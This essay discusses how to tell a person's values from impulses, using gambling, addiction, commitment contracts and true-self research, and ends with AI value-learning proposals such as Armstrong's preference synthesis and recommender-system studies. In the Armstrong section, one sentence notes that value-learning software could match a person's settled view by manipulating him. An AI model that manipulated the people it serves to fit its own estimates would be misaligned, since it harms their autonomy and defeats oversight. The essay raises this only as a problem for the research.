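People may also sign a contract because someone offers it to them. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 people, offering contracts that penalized going to the gym too rarely. Many accepted. The researchers also offered contracts that penalized going too often. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer.

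It is hard to find a consistent set of values behind both choices. Perhaps these people misunderstood the contracts, chose carelessly, or wanted to please whoever was asking. Carrera and colleagues also found that signing had little to do with whether someone was inconsistent over time. When they gave participants information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, although we would expect it to rise under the theory of present bias. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on the whole.

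Politeness can badly distort such results. If 20 of 100 gym members want a contract and half of the other 80 accept one to be polite, then two-thirds of the 60 who sign don't want it.

One remedy is to charge for the contract. Schilbach reports that in an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 59% of American students accepted a binding commitment about their future work when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. The drivers in Schilbach's own study gave up far more relative to their income, and did so in three separate weeks, so they had time to notice the cost. He accepts that some may still have wanted to look respectable. Allcott and colleagues respond directly to Carrera's team, reporting that their participants kept resetting and using their limits for twelve weeks, and that those who used them more also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems.

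There is less evidence about gambling. In a trial, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, invited about 24,000 customers of the betting firm bet365 to set a limit on their deposits. Only 861, under 4%, did so. Perhaps the others were happy with their betting or thought they could manage it without help.

They may also have been wrong about what it cost them. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) found in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* that frequent sports bettors in the United States expected on average to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they staked. The bettors also had significant self-control problems, but these affected their betting less than their optimism did. In *The Rise of Sports Betting* (2026), a Stanford IFDM policy brief on the study, the researchers describe voluntary limits as largely ineffective.

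If our bettor thinks the later harm from a night's betting is 8 when it is really 15, then on the day before, betting seems worth (10 − 8)/2 = +1. He plans to bet and sees no reason to stop himself. He needs the information that Yudkowsky's "knew more" condition or Brandt's monthly figure would give him, rather than a stronger way to bind himself. So before a helper infers anything from whether someone binds himself, it should check how much harm he believes the behavior will do.

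### Why should the earlier choice win?

Suppose the bettor passes every such check. He knows his losses, pays for the block, renews it for months and tells nobody about it. We can then be confident that on Monday he wants to stop himself betting on Thursday. But on Thursday he wants to bet, and he might be just as willing to pay for an arrangement that stopped him from blocking the site on Mondays.

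The best argument for trusting his judgment on Monday is that it is impartial. On Monday the pleasure and the cost are both some way off, and he weighs them equally. He would make the same judgment on Tuesday and Wednesday, and again on Friday when he sees his balance, and would disagree only on the night itself.

But the preference a person holds most of the time isn't always the best guide to what they value. In 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported on pregnant women who said, a month before giving birth and again in early labour, that they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Many of them changed their minds during active labour, and a month after the birth they again preferred to have avoided it. Their wishes followed the same pattern as the bettor's, yet few people would say that a woman in severe pain has temporarily lost sight of her values. She knows something about the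 pain that she didn't know a month earlier and may not fully remember a month later. Similarly, the bettor may underrate the excitement of a match when he thinks about it on a Monday.

Present bias can also make people too ready to bind themselves. Suppose signing a strict contract gives the bettor an immediate feeling of virtue worth 2 but leaves him 3 worse off later. Because he gives the later loss half weight, signing seems worth 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 to him, and the immediate feeling tempts him into signing.

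Philosophers have discussed whether an earlier resolution still has any authority after a person's preferences change. *Resolution and Resolve* (Bruxvoort, 2023) describes Michael Bratman's example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate after two beers. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book. After the first beer she briefly prefers another, though she doesn't feel compelled to drink it. Bratman answers that Ann has a reason to stick to her plan if she knows she would later regret giving in and be glad to have held out. This reasoning would favour what the bettor wanted on Monday, but also the women's wish to avoid anaesthesia.

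Richard Holton thinks a resolution contains two intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. Alida Liberman objects that whatever tempts a person to bet will also tempt him to drop the second intention. She proposes replacing it with a desire not to reconsider, but Bruxvoort thinks temptation can overcome this desire just as easily. The difficulty resembles Watson's objection to Frankfurt, since adding another attitude in support of the resolution doesn't explain why the resolution should win. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to become someone who isn't tempted, which would be good advice for the bettor if we already knew that he ought to stop.

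### Leaving out suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel favour Monday for a different reason. They argue that the choice on Thursday may be a malfunction. In their 2004 theory of addiction, a person is usually in a "cold" state, in which he chooses what he really prefers. Cues can push him into a "hot" state, in which he takes the drug regardless of what he prefers. Past use makes the hot state more likely. He knows this, so while he is cold he chooses between ways of living that expose him to more or fewer cues, as the bettor does when he decides whether to have dinner at the casino.

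They compare such choices to those of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping off the kerb, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would infer that these visitors enjoy looking left or want a car to hit them. They want to cross safely and have made a mistake.

The comparison with a tourist who looks the wrong way before crossing the road is persuasive because we already know what the tourist wants, whereas we are still trying to establish what the bettor wants. The evidence on wanting and liking gives the theory some support. But a man who spends an afternoon studying the form and compares odds on three sites before placing a modest bet seems to be acting more deliberately than the tourist.

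In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more general rule that doesn't assume a true preference behind people's choices. Under this rule, staying in is better for the bettor than betting if, across all the choices that count, he never bets when he could stay in. In our example, staying in is better if betting costs more than 20, and betting is better if it costs less than 10. Between 10 and 20, he plans one thing and does the other, and the rule doesn't rank options when his choices conflict.

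An economist can shrink this gap by leaving out suspect choices. He needs evidence that something went wrong in the choosing, such as the person misunderstanding or overlooking an option. Conflict with an earlier choice isn't enough. Schilbach's study provides some evidence of this kind. Drivers with more alcohol in their blood were less likely to choose the sobriety scheme. Men he paid to stay sober saved over 50% more than a control group, although their income after spending on drink had hardly changed, which suggests that alcohol itself makes people favour the present. If the bettor unblocks the site only after four pints, his drinking gives us a reason to set that choice aside, whether or not we disapprove of gambling.

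If he does it while sober and attentive, the rule gives his wife no ranking. She may find that unhelpful, but it accurately reflects his choices.

### Temptation without a change of mind

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) describe a week like the bettor's without assuming that his preferences change. In their theory, people have preferences between menus, the sets of options they might face later. A tempting item can make a menu worse even for someone who doesn't choose it, because resisting it takes effort.

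Suppose staying in has a value of 0, betting has a value of 10 − 15 = −5, and resisting the open site subtracts t. With the site open, he ends up with −t if he stays in and −5 if he bets, since he then has nothing to resist. So he resists when t is less than 5 and bets when it is more. At t = 3, he would not have bet, but a block is still worth 3 to him because he no longer has to resist. At t = 8, he would have bet, and the block is worth 5.

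The case of t = 3 separates this theory from Laibson's formula, under which a man who expects to stay in gains nothing from a block. Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested the theory with students who had to do a tedious task while a tempting story was available. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have access to the story even though they expected to resist it. When she gave some of these students access anyway, almost all resisted.

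If the bettor is like these students, he blocks the site partly to have a peaceful evening. In that case, he wants the same things all week, including not having to face the choice, so his wife can help him on Thursday without overruling anything he wants.

But the theory bases the value of −5 on what he would choose in advance, if he had to settle the matter then, and counts whatever pulls him the other way on the night as temptation. It doesn't explain why Monday's ranking should have this role. Someone who favored his Thursday preference could call the same pull enjoyment and Monday's ranking prudishness. Gul and Pesendorfer probably wouldn't mind, since they think economists should describe choices and leave it to others to say what is good for people.

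### The rational agent inside

When behavioural economists find that people choose inconsistently, they usually try to work out what the same people would have chosen without their errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this preference purification. They argued that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

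"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a man in a cafeteria who takes cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. An economist might say that he has a true preference, which the display interferes with. The paper tests this idea by imagining a version of him with perfect knowledge, attention and self-control. With better reasoning, he could work out how many calories the cake has, but not how much he should want it. He might still want whichever he sees first without making any error of logic, in which case he has no hidden preference to recover.

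The charge applies to the present-bias formula. An economist who sets β to 1 gets −5 for a night's betting and may report this as what the man really wants. But nothing in the data shows the man weighing every day equally. The economist introduced that assumption by deciding that the correct value of β is 1.

Sugden would instead judge policies by the opportunities they give people, without asking which of their preferences are authentic. He has in mind a person who treats all his choices as his own, including past ones he wouldn't make today. If the bettor saw his week this way, he would find nothing wrong with blocking the site on Monday and unblocking it on Thursday. But a man who is miserable about his week can hardly see it that way, and that may be why he is asking for help.

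The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. In his view, people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them, and better evidence when they aren't misinformed or confused. Someone who corrects a particular mistake needn't claim that the person already had a complete and consistent set of preferences.

This seems right about the sports bettors who expect to break even. We can tell them about the 7.5 cents and see what they do, without any theory of their inner selves. It is less convincing for present bias. A man who gives tonight double weight needn't believe anything false, so anyone who corrects him has to argue that this is a bad way to live or point out that he thinks so himself. Appealing to his own opinion makes endorsement the test again, and his answer may depend on which day we ask him.

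### Self-control in the service of other aims

All these theories assume that when someone controls himself, he is protecting what he thinks matters more. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that this is often untrue. She discusses Alfred Mele's example of Bruce, a boy whose friends press him to help them break into a house. He thinks he shouldn't but goes along with it, and then has to fight his fear to keep from running away. Jeanette Kennett likewise points out that an alcoholic may need self-control to keep drinking.

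Koi's example of Jenny is the closest to self-binding. Jenny is a professional athlete who has decided it would be best to retire, because her injuries hurt and she has come to resent the sport. She can afford to stop. Yet she keeps training and sticks to a strict diet and a fixed bedtime. If we judged her values by what she makes herself do, we would conclude that athletics is among the things she values most.

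One reply is that Jenny must still rank sport above retirement, whatever she says, or she wouldn't work so hard at it. Koi rejects such redescriptions. She defines self-control as whatever a person uses to keep to an intention despite a competing motive, and people can intend things that they don't think best. The reply also treats any sufficiently determined behaviour as a preference, which is the same weakness that Caplan's account of addiction has.

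The same could happen with a commitment device. Jenny might promise her coach £500 if she misses a session. Huck Finn, in a moment of resolve, might have asked someone to make sure he turned Jim in.

People also bind themselves to affect what others think of them. Bruxvoort quotes a definition of commitment devices by the economists Bryan, Karlan and Nelson that excludes arrangements with a strategic purpose towards others. By that standard, the bettor's block isn't a commitment device if he sets it up every Monday so that his wife will see. Giné and colleagues raise a similar doubt about locked savings accounts, which people may open to keep money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for loans.

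Many values never lead people to make a contract with themselves. A father who loves his daughter doesn't need the threat of a fine to visit her in hospital. A man who likes spontaneity would dislike binding himself, so a helper who looked only for self-binding would miss what he cares about. And a person with a tic might pay a great deal to be rid of it, but a fine wouldn't help because it would only add to the strain of holding the tic back.

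## Can people's own accounts of addiction and impulsiveness settle the matter?

A father who loves his daughter can say so, and the bettor can say whether betting matters to him. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to what the bettor says as much as to his bets. But most of us assume that people know something about what they care about and usually try to tell the truth. On that assumption, their accounts are evidence, and we can ask how good that evidence is.

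### Feeling like oneself on drugs

*The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction* (McConnell and Snoek, 2018) draws on 145 interviews with 69 people recruited at a detox centre and an opioid treatment centre in Sydney. The researchers asked each person for their life story, including what they found important and where they expected to be in a year. They re-interviewed as many people as they could over about three years, and 18 completed all four interviews.

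Joshua, who used heroin, said that to get money he did things every day that he didn't want to do, then took the drug to forget them. He sounds like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Hayden was also trying to stop, but he said he felt like himself only when he was using. Craig had used drugs for more than half his life and no longer knew what was normal for him. Nicole remembered being loving and thoughtful before she took drugs, and felt she was becoming that person again. But when she lost her temper with another student in a university library, she blamed her "old self", meaning the addicted one. She hoped that only the loving, thoughtful self was really her.

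If we took these remarks at face value, drug use would express who Hayden is but go against who Nicole is. McConnell and Snoek instead trace Hayden's feeling to the stories people tell about themselves to make sense of their lives, which friends, relatives and doctors confirm or reject. After years of confirmation, a man accepts as fact the story that he is a drug user, and any other future feels alien to him even if he values it more. He may then keep using drugs because that is what someone like him does. McConnell and Snoek accept that physical changes also make people feel strange when they stop using drugs.

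If they are right, "this is me" and "this matters to me" are separate claims. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, requires something like both for a person to value something. On his account, the person must have a lasting positive attitude to the thing for its own sake, and must see that attitude as representing who he is and who he wants to be. The attitude must also guide his feelings and decisions, and he must know what the thing is like. These conditions exclude a sudden urge to knock down icicles and a compulsion to wash one's hands. They probably also exclude Hayden's drug use, since he is trying to find a way to be himself without it. The bettor, too, may say that he has always been a gambler and wish he hadn't been.

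McConnell and Snoek recruited their participants from people in treatment, and people who are content with their drug use have little reason to seek treatment. They also used the interviews to illustrate a theory, so we can't tell from them how common each feeling is.

### When being an addict is worth something

The philosopher Hanna Pickard thinks some people value being addicts. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), she asks why anyone keeps using drugs when the harm is severe and obvious. Part of her answer is that getting and using drugs can structure a person's days and provide most of their company, until being an addict is a large part of who they are. If they can't imagine who else they would be, recovery threatens the self they know.

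Pickard bases the explanation on a theory from social psychology. Groups have norms about what their members should want and do, and someone who values belonging to a group will try to live up to its norms. Doctors are expected to care for their patients, and addicts are expected to use drugs self-destructively. So a person who values being an addict has a motive to go on using drugs, apart from any craving.

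*Narrative Self-Constitution and Recovery from Addiction* (McConnell, 2016) discusses Kate, a woman who fits this description well. At 18 she was proud of knowing more about drugs than most people her age, and of being "cunning and resourceful". By her mid-twenties she had a daughter, was studying youth work, and hadn't used hard drugs for a few years. She says she felt she was losing her grip on who she was, more than she missed her old life. Giving it up made her feel disloyal to her past, and she was tempted to go back. Eventually she had a large poppy tattooed on her thigh to remember what she had been through, and began using her experience to help others. She is now comfortable as an "ex-user".

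Kate evidently valued her history and her sense of who she was, but she found she could keep both without taking drugs. So even where Pickard is right, we can't infer that the person values the drug itself. Drug use may be someone's only current way of belonging anywhere, and a helper could then look for another. But if they would refuse every substitute because they want this life among these people, it is harder to deny that they value it.

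An identity can also give someone's life a purpose and still disempower her, as *Addiction, Identity, and Disempowerment* argues in response to Pickard. McConnell quotes the writer Crispin Sartwell, who says that he could have done otherwise every time he raised a bottle to his lips, but did what his "identity and history demanded". This sounds more like obeying an order than pursuing something he cared about.

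What people call themselves may also affect what they do. The psychologist Robert West asked long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers, and half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" was smoking again. West's study was informal, and perhaps the first group were already less dependent. But Pickard reports that larger studies have since linked seeing oneself as a non-addict to staying off drugs, and she suspects that the label itself helps. If so, a counsellor who persuades the bettor to call himself an ex-gambler may be changing what he wants as well as finding out what it is.

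### Impulsiveness with and without medication

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often act on impulse, and those who take stimulant medication can compare how they feel with and without it. Ilina Singh's *Not Robots* (2013) draws on a study of more than 150 American and British families. The children could describe ways the drugs might make them less themselves, but most weren't worried about this. On the whole, they said the medication made them better able to behave as they should.

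However, the children associated behaving as they should with meeting other people's expectations. A boy who says he is glad to be less impulsive may mainly be glad that his teacher has stopped shouting at him. If he were free to run about all day, he might see nothing wrong with his impulsiveness.

Some adults with ADHD call their impulsiveness a defect that has lost them jobs and friendships. Others regard it as part of their character, and feel flat or dull when medication suppresses it. The two groups may not disagree, because impulsiveness includes interrupting people, buying things one can't afford, and setting off for the coast on a whim. Someone might want to stop doing the first two but keep doing the third. If a helper asks him only whether he values being impulsive, his answer will depend on which of these comes to mind.

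### During use, in withdrawal and afterwards

A person may call a drug the best thing in his life while taking it, a necessity when he runs out, and a waste of ten years once he has stopped. Each state makes his account more reliable on some points than on others.

Someone who is using a drug knows what it is like for him now, so his account of the pleasure is reliable, but he may be a poor judge of the harm. Pickard, in *Denial in Addiction*, argues that denial helps explain why people go on using drugs despite the harm. A man who doesn't accept that drinking is ruining his marriage may sincerely call it worthwhile, but he is underestimating the harm, much as the sports bettors who expected to break even underestimated their losses.

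A man in withdrawal may say that he needs the drug more than anything, but this is mainly evidence that he wants to stop feeling ill. He can also misjudge how ill he is. Victoria, another of the Sydney participants, became addicted to opiates that she took for leg pain. When she was interviewed later, her legs still hurt, but less than before, and she had concluded that the craving had made her think she was in more pain than she was. Remorse can distort people's accounts too. If the bettor swears on Friday morning that he never enjoyed a single bet, he is probably reacting to the money he lost.

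People who have recovered can compare life with the drug and life without it, usually with a clearer head. That is a good reason to give their accounts priority on how the drug harmed them and whether it had the effect they wanted. Nicole had taken crystal methamphetamine because it made her confident. Looking back, she thought it had worked only briefly and had made her mental health worse.

Ex-addicts are less reliable on whether the drug ever gave them anything worth having. Their memory of its attractions may have faded, as the memory of labour pain does. Pickard's theory also implies that people who value being ex-addicts will try to believe and want what ex-addicts are supposed to believe and want. McConnell and Snoek note that people in treatment tend to tell the kind of story their treatment provides, such as the Twelve-Step account in which a person must hit rock bottom before recovering.

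Not everyone recovers from addiction. Suppose that 30 of 100 people addicted to a drug recover, and 27 of them say the drug was never part of who they were. Of the 70 who still use it, 35 say the same. Someone who interviewed only those who recovered would report that 90% disown the drug, but the figure for the whole group is 62%.

Whether recovery feels like returning to oneself must also depend on who the person was before the addiction. Gligorov and Cowan describe two kinds of identity crisis. A person may find that her addiction conflicts with the self she had before it, which can motivate her to recover. Or she may find that recovery requires a self she has never had, which can make recovery harder. A woman who became addicted at 40 is more likely to face the first kind, while a man who started at 14 is more likely to face the second. He may feel unlike himself for years after he stops,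 even if he valued the drug no more than she did.

So recovered people deserve priority on some questions, but no state entitles a person to priority on all of them. A person's remarks are most informative when they go against the pull of the state he is in. If a man says in the middle of an enjoyable evening's drinking that he wishes he could stop, a hangover can't explain his remark. And if a woman who has been sober for ten years says that she loved the drug and lost something when she gave it up, she isn't repeating what her recovery group expects. This is partly why Kate's loyalty to her past is credible.

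### Observers' morals and the "true self"

Families and doctors also have opinions about which desires are really a person's own, and these opinions closely follow their views about what is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) showed this by telling participants about strangers who had changed. Some had changed for the better, for instance by overcoming alcoholism or starting to treat their children well. Others had changed for the worse in the same respects, or in neutral ways, such as coming to prefer dogs to cats. Participants said whether each change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest part of their being), a "surface self" picked up from society, or neither. They were more likely to attribute the good changes to the true self.

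In a second experiment, participants read about people who had changed in ways that liberals and conservatives might judge differently. One person had gone from homosexuality to heterosexuality, and another from atheism to religion. Others had stopped denying global warming or had become less sexist. Participants rated how much something deep within the person had always been calling for the change. Liberals and conservatives each tended to attribute changes to the true self when those changes fitted their own values.

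Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. The table gives each effect as a partial eta squared, a number from 0 to 1 that measures the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the difference under study, after allowing for the other differences in the analysis.

| What made the difference | Original effect | Lee and Feldman's effect |
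|---|---|---|
| Good or bad change, with a choice between true self and surface self | 0.39 (130 people) | 0.20 |
| Good or bad change, with ratings on a scale | 0.33 (130 people) | 0.22 |
| Whether the change fitted the participant's politics | 0.04 (201 people) | 0.35 |

The first two effects shrank in the larger sample but were still large by the usual standards of psychology. The political effect was so small in the original study that its margin of error reached zero, but in the larger sample it was the largest of the three. Lee and Feldman also found that people were slightly more inclined to see the true self in changes that fitted social norms.

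*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes earlier findings that people's opinions about what someone values, and about whether he has shown weakness of will, depend on whether they approve of his behaviour. So two observers may agree on every fact about what the bettor does, yet one who disapproves of gambling may call his betting a weakness while the other calls it a hobby he loves.

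*Addiction, Identity, Morality* (Earp, Skorburg and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of experiments with 3,620 participants in all. In the first, Americans read little more than that someone had become addicted to a drug, and they rated him much nearer to "a completely different person" than to "completely the same person". Four further experiments traced this mainly to a belief that his moral character had got worse and that he had moved away from a true self that was good. When the bettor's wife says that the man who bets isn't really her husband, she may mean that her husband never used to lie to her. That matters to their marriage, but it isn't evidence about whether he values betting.

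People can apply the same standard to themselves. In other experiments, participants who thought about their own immoral behaviour felt afterwards that they knew themselves less well. When Nicole decides that she is really the caring person, she may be reasoning about herself as other participants did about strangers.

A person with an addiction may also say what the people around her want to hear. Isabel, whose recovery McConnell describes, went through several rounds of treatment for an addiction to opiates and other drugs. With her earlier key workers she would "play the game" by acting the perfect patient, and then relapse. What she told them would have reflected the staff's values rather than her own.

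### A desire that psychiatrists called a disorder

Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Many gay people accepted this view of themselves, and some asked doctors to rid them of their desires. By the endorsement test, their same-sex attraction wasn't among their values, and a helper should have helped them get rid of it.

The association continued to diagnose a disorder in people who were distressed by their homosexuality, which it later named ego-dystonic homosexuality. The diagnosis thus depended, much like Frankfurt's test, on whether the person wanted to have the desire. The association dropped it in 1987, noting in its revised manual that almost all gay people in the United States had first gone through a phase of not wanting to be gay. A helper who acted on what they said during that phase would have tried to remove a desire that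 many of them later built their lives around.

Knobe discusses the case of Mark Pierpont, a follower of the Christian "ex-gay" movement who was torn between his faith and his attraction to men. According to The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), Knobe thinks people's views of Pierpont's true self will depend on whether they regard a gay life as worth living. Noah Millman replied that, from Pierpont's own perspective, the real him is probably the one in conflict, since the desire and the repression both come from him. A helper who followed Millman would record both the desire and the repression as values and try to find Pierpont a life with room for each.

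This seems right for Pierpont and might suit a bettor who is truly of two minds. It suits Joshua less well, because nothing he says about heroin suggests he still sees any good in it. If we ignored all disapproval because of the history of homosexuality, we would have to ignore what Joshua says about his own life.

### Which accounts to believe

A person's account is better evidence if they would have been unlikely to give it had it been false. Suppose a counsellor thinks there is a 50% chance that the bettor wants to be free of the urge to bet. In a counselling session, he has a 95% chance of saying he does if it's true, and still an 80% chance if it's false, because the session encourages that answer. Hearing him say it should therefore raise the counsellor's estimate only to 95/(95 + 80), or about 54%. In a diary that nobody else will read, the chances of his writing it might be 70% if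 it's true and 10% if it's false, so a diary entry would raise the estimate to 70/(70 + 10), or about 88%.

Privacy is one of several features that make a false account less likely. If the bettor says the same thing on Thursday as on Monday, his mood is probably not the cause. If he has to give something up to act on it, he is less likely to be saying it to please his wife. If other gamblers say it in anonymous surveys, where their answers can't put a job or marriage at risk, he is less likely to be repeating what people in trouble learn to say.

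These checks are good at detecting people who only pretend to disown a desire, but not people who disown it out of shame. A gay man in 1955 might have condemned his desires for thirty years, as firmly in private prayer as in public, and spent his savings on treatment. He would have done badly only on the last check, because men like him had a great deal to gain from being, or seeming, heterosexual.

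We therefore also need to ask what the person is complaining about, and whether it would still trouble them if nobody disapproved. Gay men in the 1950s risked arrest, dismissal and the loss of their families, and all these harms came from other people's disapproval. Only some of the harms of addiction do. Hien, another participant in Sydney, said that people judged drug users, were scared of them and treated them as nobodies. Greater tolerance would spare him that, but it wouldn't heal the sores and abscesses on Isabel's legs, or remove her fear of dying and leaving her daughter without a mother at about the age when she had lost her own. People also try to cut down on things that hardly anyone condemns, as did the Americans who set limits on their own Instagram use.

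The bettor would have lost his rent money even if everyone he knew admired gambling, so his complaint about money doesn't depend on stigma. His wife could ask him, on a Monday and again on a Thursday, whether he would still want to be rid of the urge to bet if the stakes were tiny and she didn't mind. If he says yes both times, perhaps because he loses whole evenings to it and can't remember enjoying them, she has good evidence that betting isn't one of his values. If he says he would keep the urge, then on Mondays he is disowning the debt and the quarrels, and she shouldn't conclude that he sees nothing worthwhile in betting.

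## How have researchers tried to build systems that follow values rather than impulses?

The bettor's wife uses judgment she couldn't easily put into words when she decides how far to believe him. Anyone who wants software to act on his values has to spell out that judgment or say how the software should acquire it. Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate wants from errors, and Armstrong later attempted a complete procedure.

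### Adding up one person's preferences

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, his term for the comparisons a person makes mentally between two situations that differ in one respect, such as a Thursday with a bet and the same Thursday without one. Some preferences, which he calls meta-preferences, are about other preferences. The software estimates how strongly the person holds each preference and combines them all into a utility function.

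*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* asks only that the result not be disastrous by the person's current values, and that a strongly held value have a strong influence unless the person's other values oppose it. It doesn't aim for an elegant theory. Its example is someone who likes bacon and wants to be slim. Given suitable assumptions, software can find evidence of both desires, because the person sometimes eats bacon, feels ashamed about it, and occasionally takes steps to keep it out of reach.

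A quirk gets no weight in the utility function if the person objects to it more strongly than they feel it. *Full toy model for preference learning* describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. Sloppy training has also given it odd preferences about where objects sit on the conveyor belt. But the robot has a stronger meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which reduces the weight of the conveyor-belt preferences to zero.

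Suppose the bettor rates the appeal of betting at 9 on Thursdays and 1 on Mondays, for an average of 5. He also holds, with strength 3, that his urge to bet shouldn't count, so betting keeps a weight of 5 − 3 = 2. At strength 6, the weight would be 0 rather than −1, because disowning a desire to bet isn't the same as wanting to avoid bets. Armstrong makes the same point with the example that saying you aren't worried about your weight doesn't mean you want to be fat.

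Armstrong also considers reducing each weight by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the person's answers vary. The bettor's standard deviation is 4, so the weight on betting starts at 5 − 4 = 1, and his objection lowers it to 0. We can't tell from his answers which rule to use. He may have an opinion about that, and Armstrong lets such opinions count, but their effect depends on how much weight the standard rule has by default, which the designer has to choose.

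Preferences also have to cover things the person has never considered. If a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as partly a red cube, or put it in a spare bin. Similarly, the bettor may object to betting but never have thought about phone games that sell random prizes. By episode 18 (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Armstrong was working on such problems under the name concept extrapolation.

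### Errors by the person's own account

Armstrong suggests using people's own models of themselves to identify their errors, instead of having the designer list them. He imagines someone whose valuation of an object shifts with an irrelevant number she has just seen, like the shoppers whose offers followed their social security digits. When she plans ahead, she predicts her valuation from what the object is worth to her and leaves the number out. Armstrong thinks we could take her self-model as the correct account of her values and treat the number's influence as a bias. His case is stronger if she also arranges not to see the number whenever she realizes it affects her.

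This works well for an influence that nobody would defend. The bettor's self-model is less reliable. When he predicts on Monday what he would want from an evening, he probably leaves out the nine o'clock message, but he may also leave out the phone calls to his brother. Armstrong recognized that he still had to deal with errors and contradictions in self-models.

A commenter raised the harder case of a philosopher who uses heroin. The drug feels the same to him each time, but he keeps changing his mind about whether it gives him what he fully wants, perhaps after introspection, a new argument or seeing brain scans. He can never be sure that his latest view is final. The commenter suggested going by something like the philosopher's extrapolated volition, but worried that the philosopher's opinion might never settle and that there might be no fact about whether the drive is a value or a bias.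 Armstrong agreed that the matter is indeterminate in principle, but thought we could make some good judgments in practice.

Armstrong's procedure uses a person's expected future opinions where his present ones are unformed or likely to change. Suppose the philosopher is equally likely to end up giving heroin a weight of 1 or a weight of 0. The software averages these and uses 0.5, so whichever weight he settles on, the software will be using a different one. He might reasonably want its weight to match his, but Armstrong points out that the software could achieve this by manipulating him.

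A commenter on *A theory of human values* thought that designers must at some point hand control to a reflection procedure they specified in advance. In the philosopher's case, someone would have to decide how long he gets to think, which arguments he hears first, and what happens if he is still undecided at the end.

### When more use means less benefit

Recommendation systems already act on guesses about what people want, usually based on what people click and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a company that cares only about making its users happy.

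Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self enjoys the items for a while and then wants to stop, but it can't leave until an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It takes this into account when deciding whether to open the app.

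Let v be the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested, and let 1 be the worth of spending the same time on something else. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self carries on with probability p. The expected benefit and length of a visit are then

benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

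In each formula the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those he watches after he has had enough, each of which costs him 1. Suppose v is 2 and q is 0.8, so that he wants five items on average, and the company gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching:

| Chance that the impulsive self carries on (p) | Items watched per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
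|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because he stays away | 0 (a visit would bring −4) |

The company sees visits get longer until the user abruptly quits. It could also have raised visits to nine items by making videos that stayed interesting for longer, with q at 8/9 and p at 0, and the benefit would then have been 9 instead of 1. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the length of the visits, and neither could a charity or a browser plug-in with only the same data.

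Making videos harder to stop watching can be good if it also makes them better. If v is 2 + 0.8p, for example, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host, who can safely keep refilling the salad bowl but should be more careful with the potato chips, though there is no need to ban them.

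The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. If a man laughs at all four of the extra videos, the formula doesn't count his enjoyment.

Clicks may also be more deliberate than the model assumes. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) argues that users act on their beliefs about the algorithm as well as on their interests. Someone who skips a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of similar ones is restricting her later choices, much as the bettor does on Mondays.

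### Feeds built on what people say they want

A company that can't learn enough from clicks can ask people what they want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the ratings to train one system to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. They then gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each, chosen by one of the systems or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. For example, the system trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

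Everyone read the recommended article in the end, whether or not they had chosen to. Apart from the first row, the table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
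| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about 19% more for the ideal recommendations. But the system that followed actual preferences did better if enjoyment is what matters in an evening's reading. People may also feel better off after an article on personal finance because they think they ought to, and nobody checked whether it improved their finances. One article is also a small test, because a feed of only worthy articles might soon drive people away. Random recommendations did worse than either system on every measure, so even the more impulsive choices gave people something they wanted.

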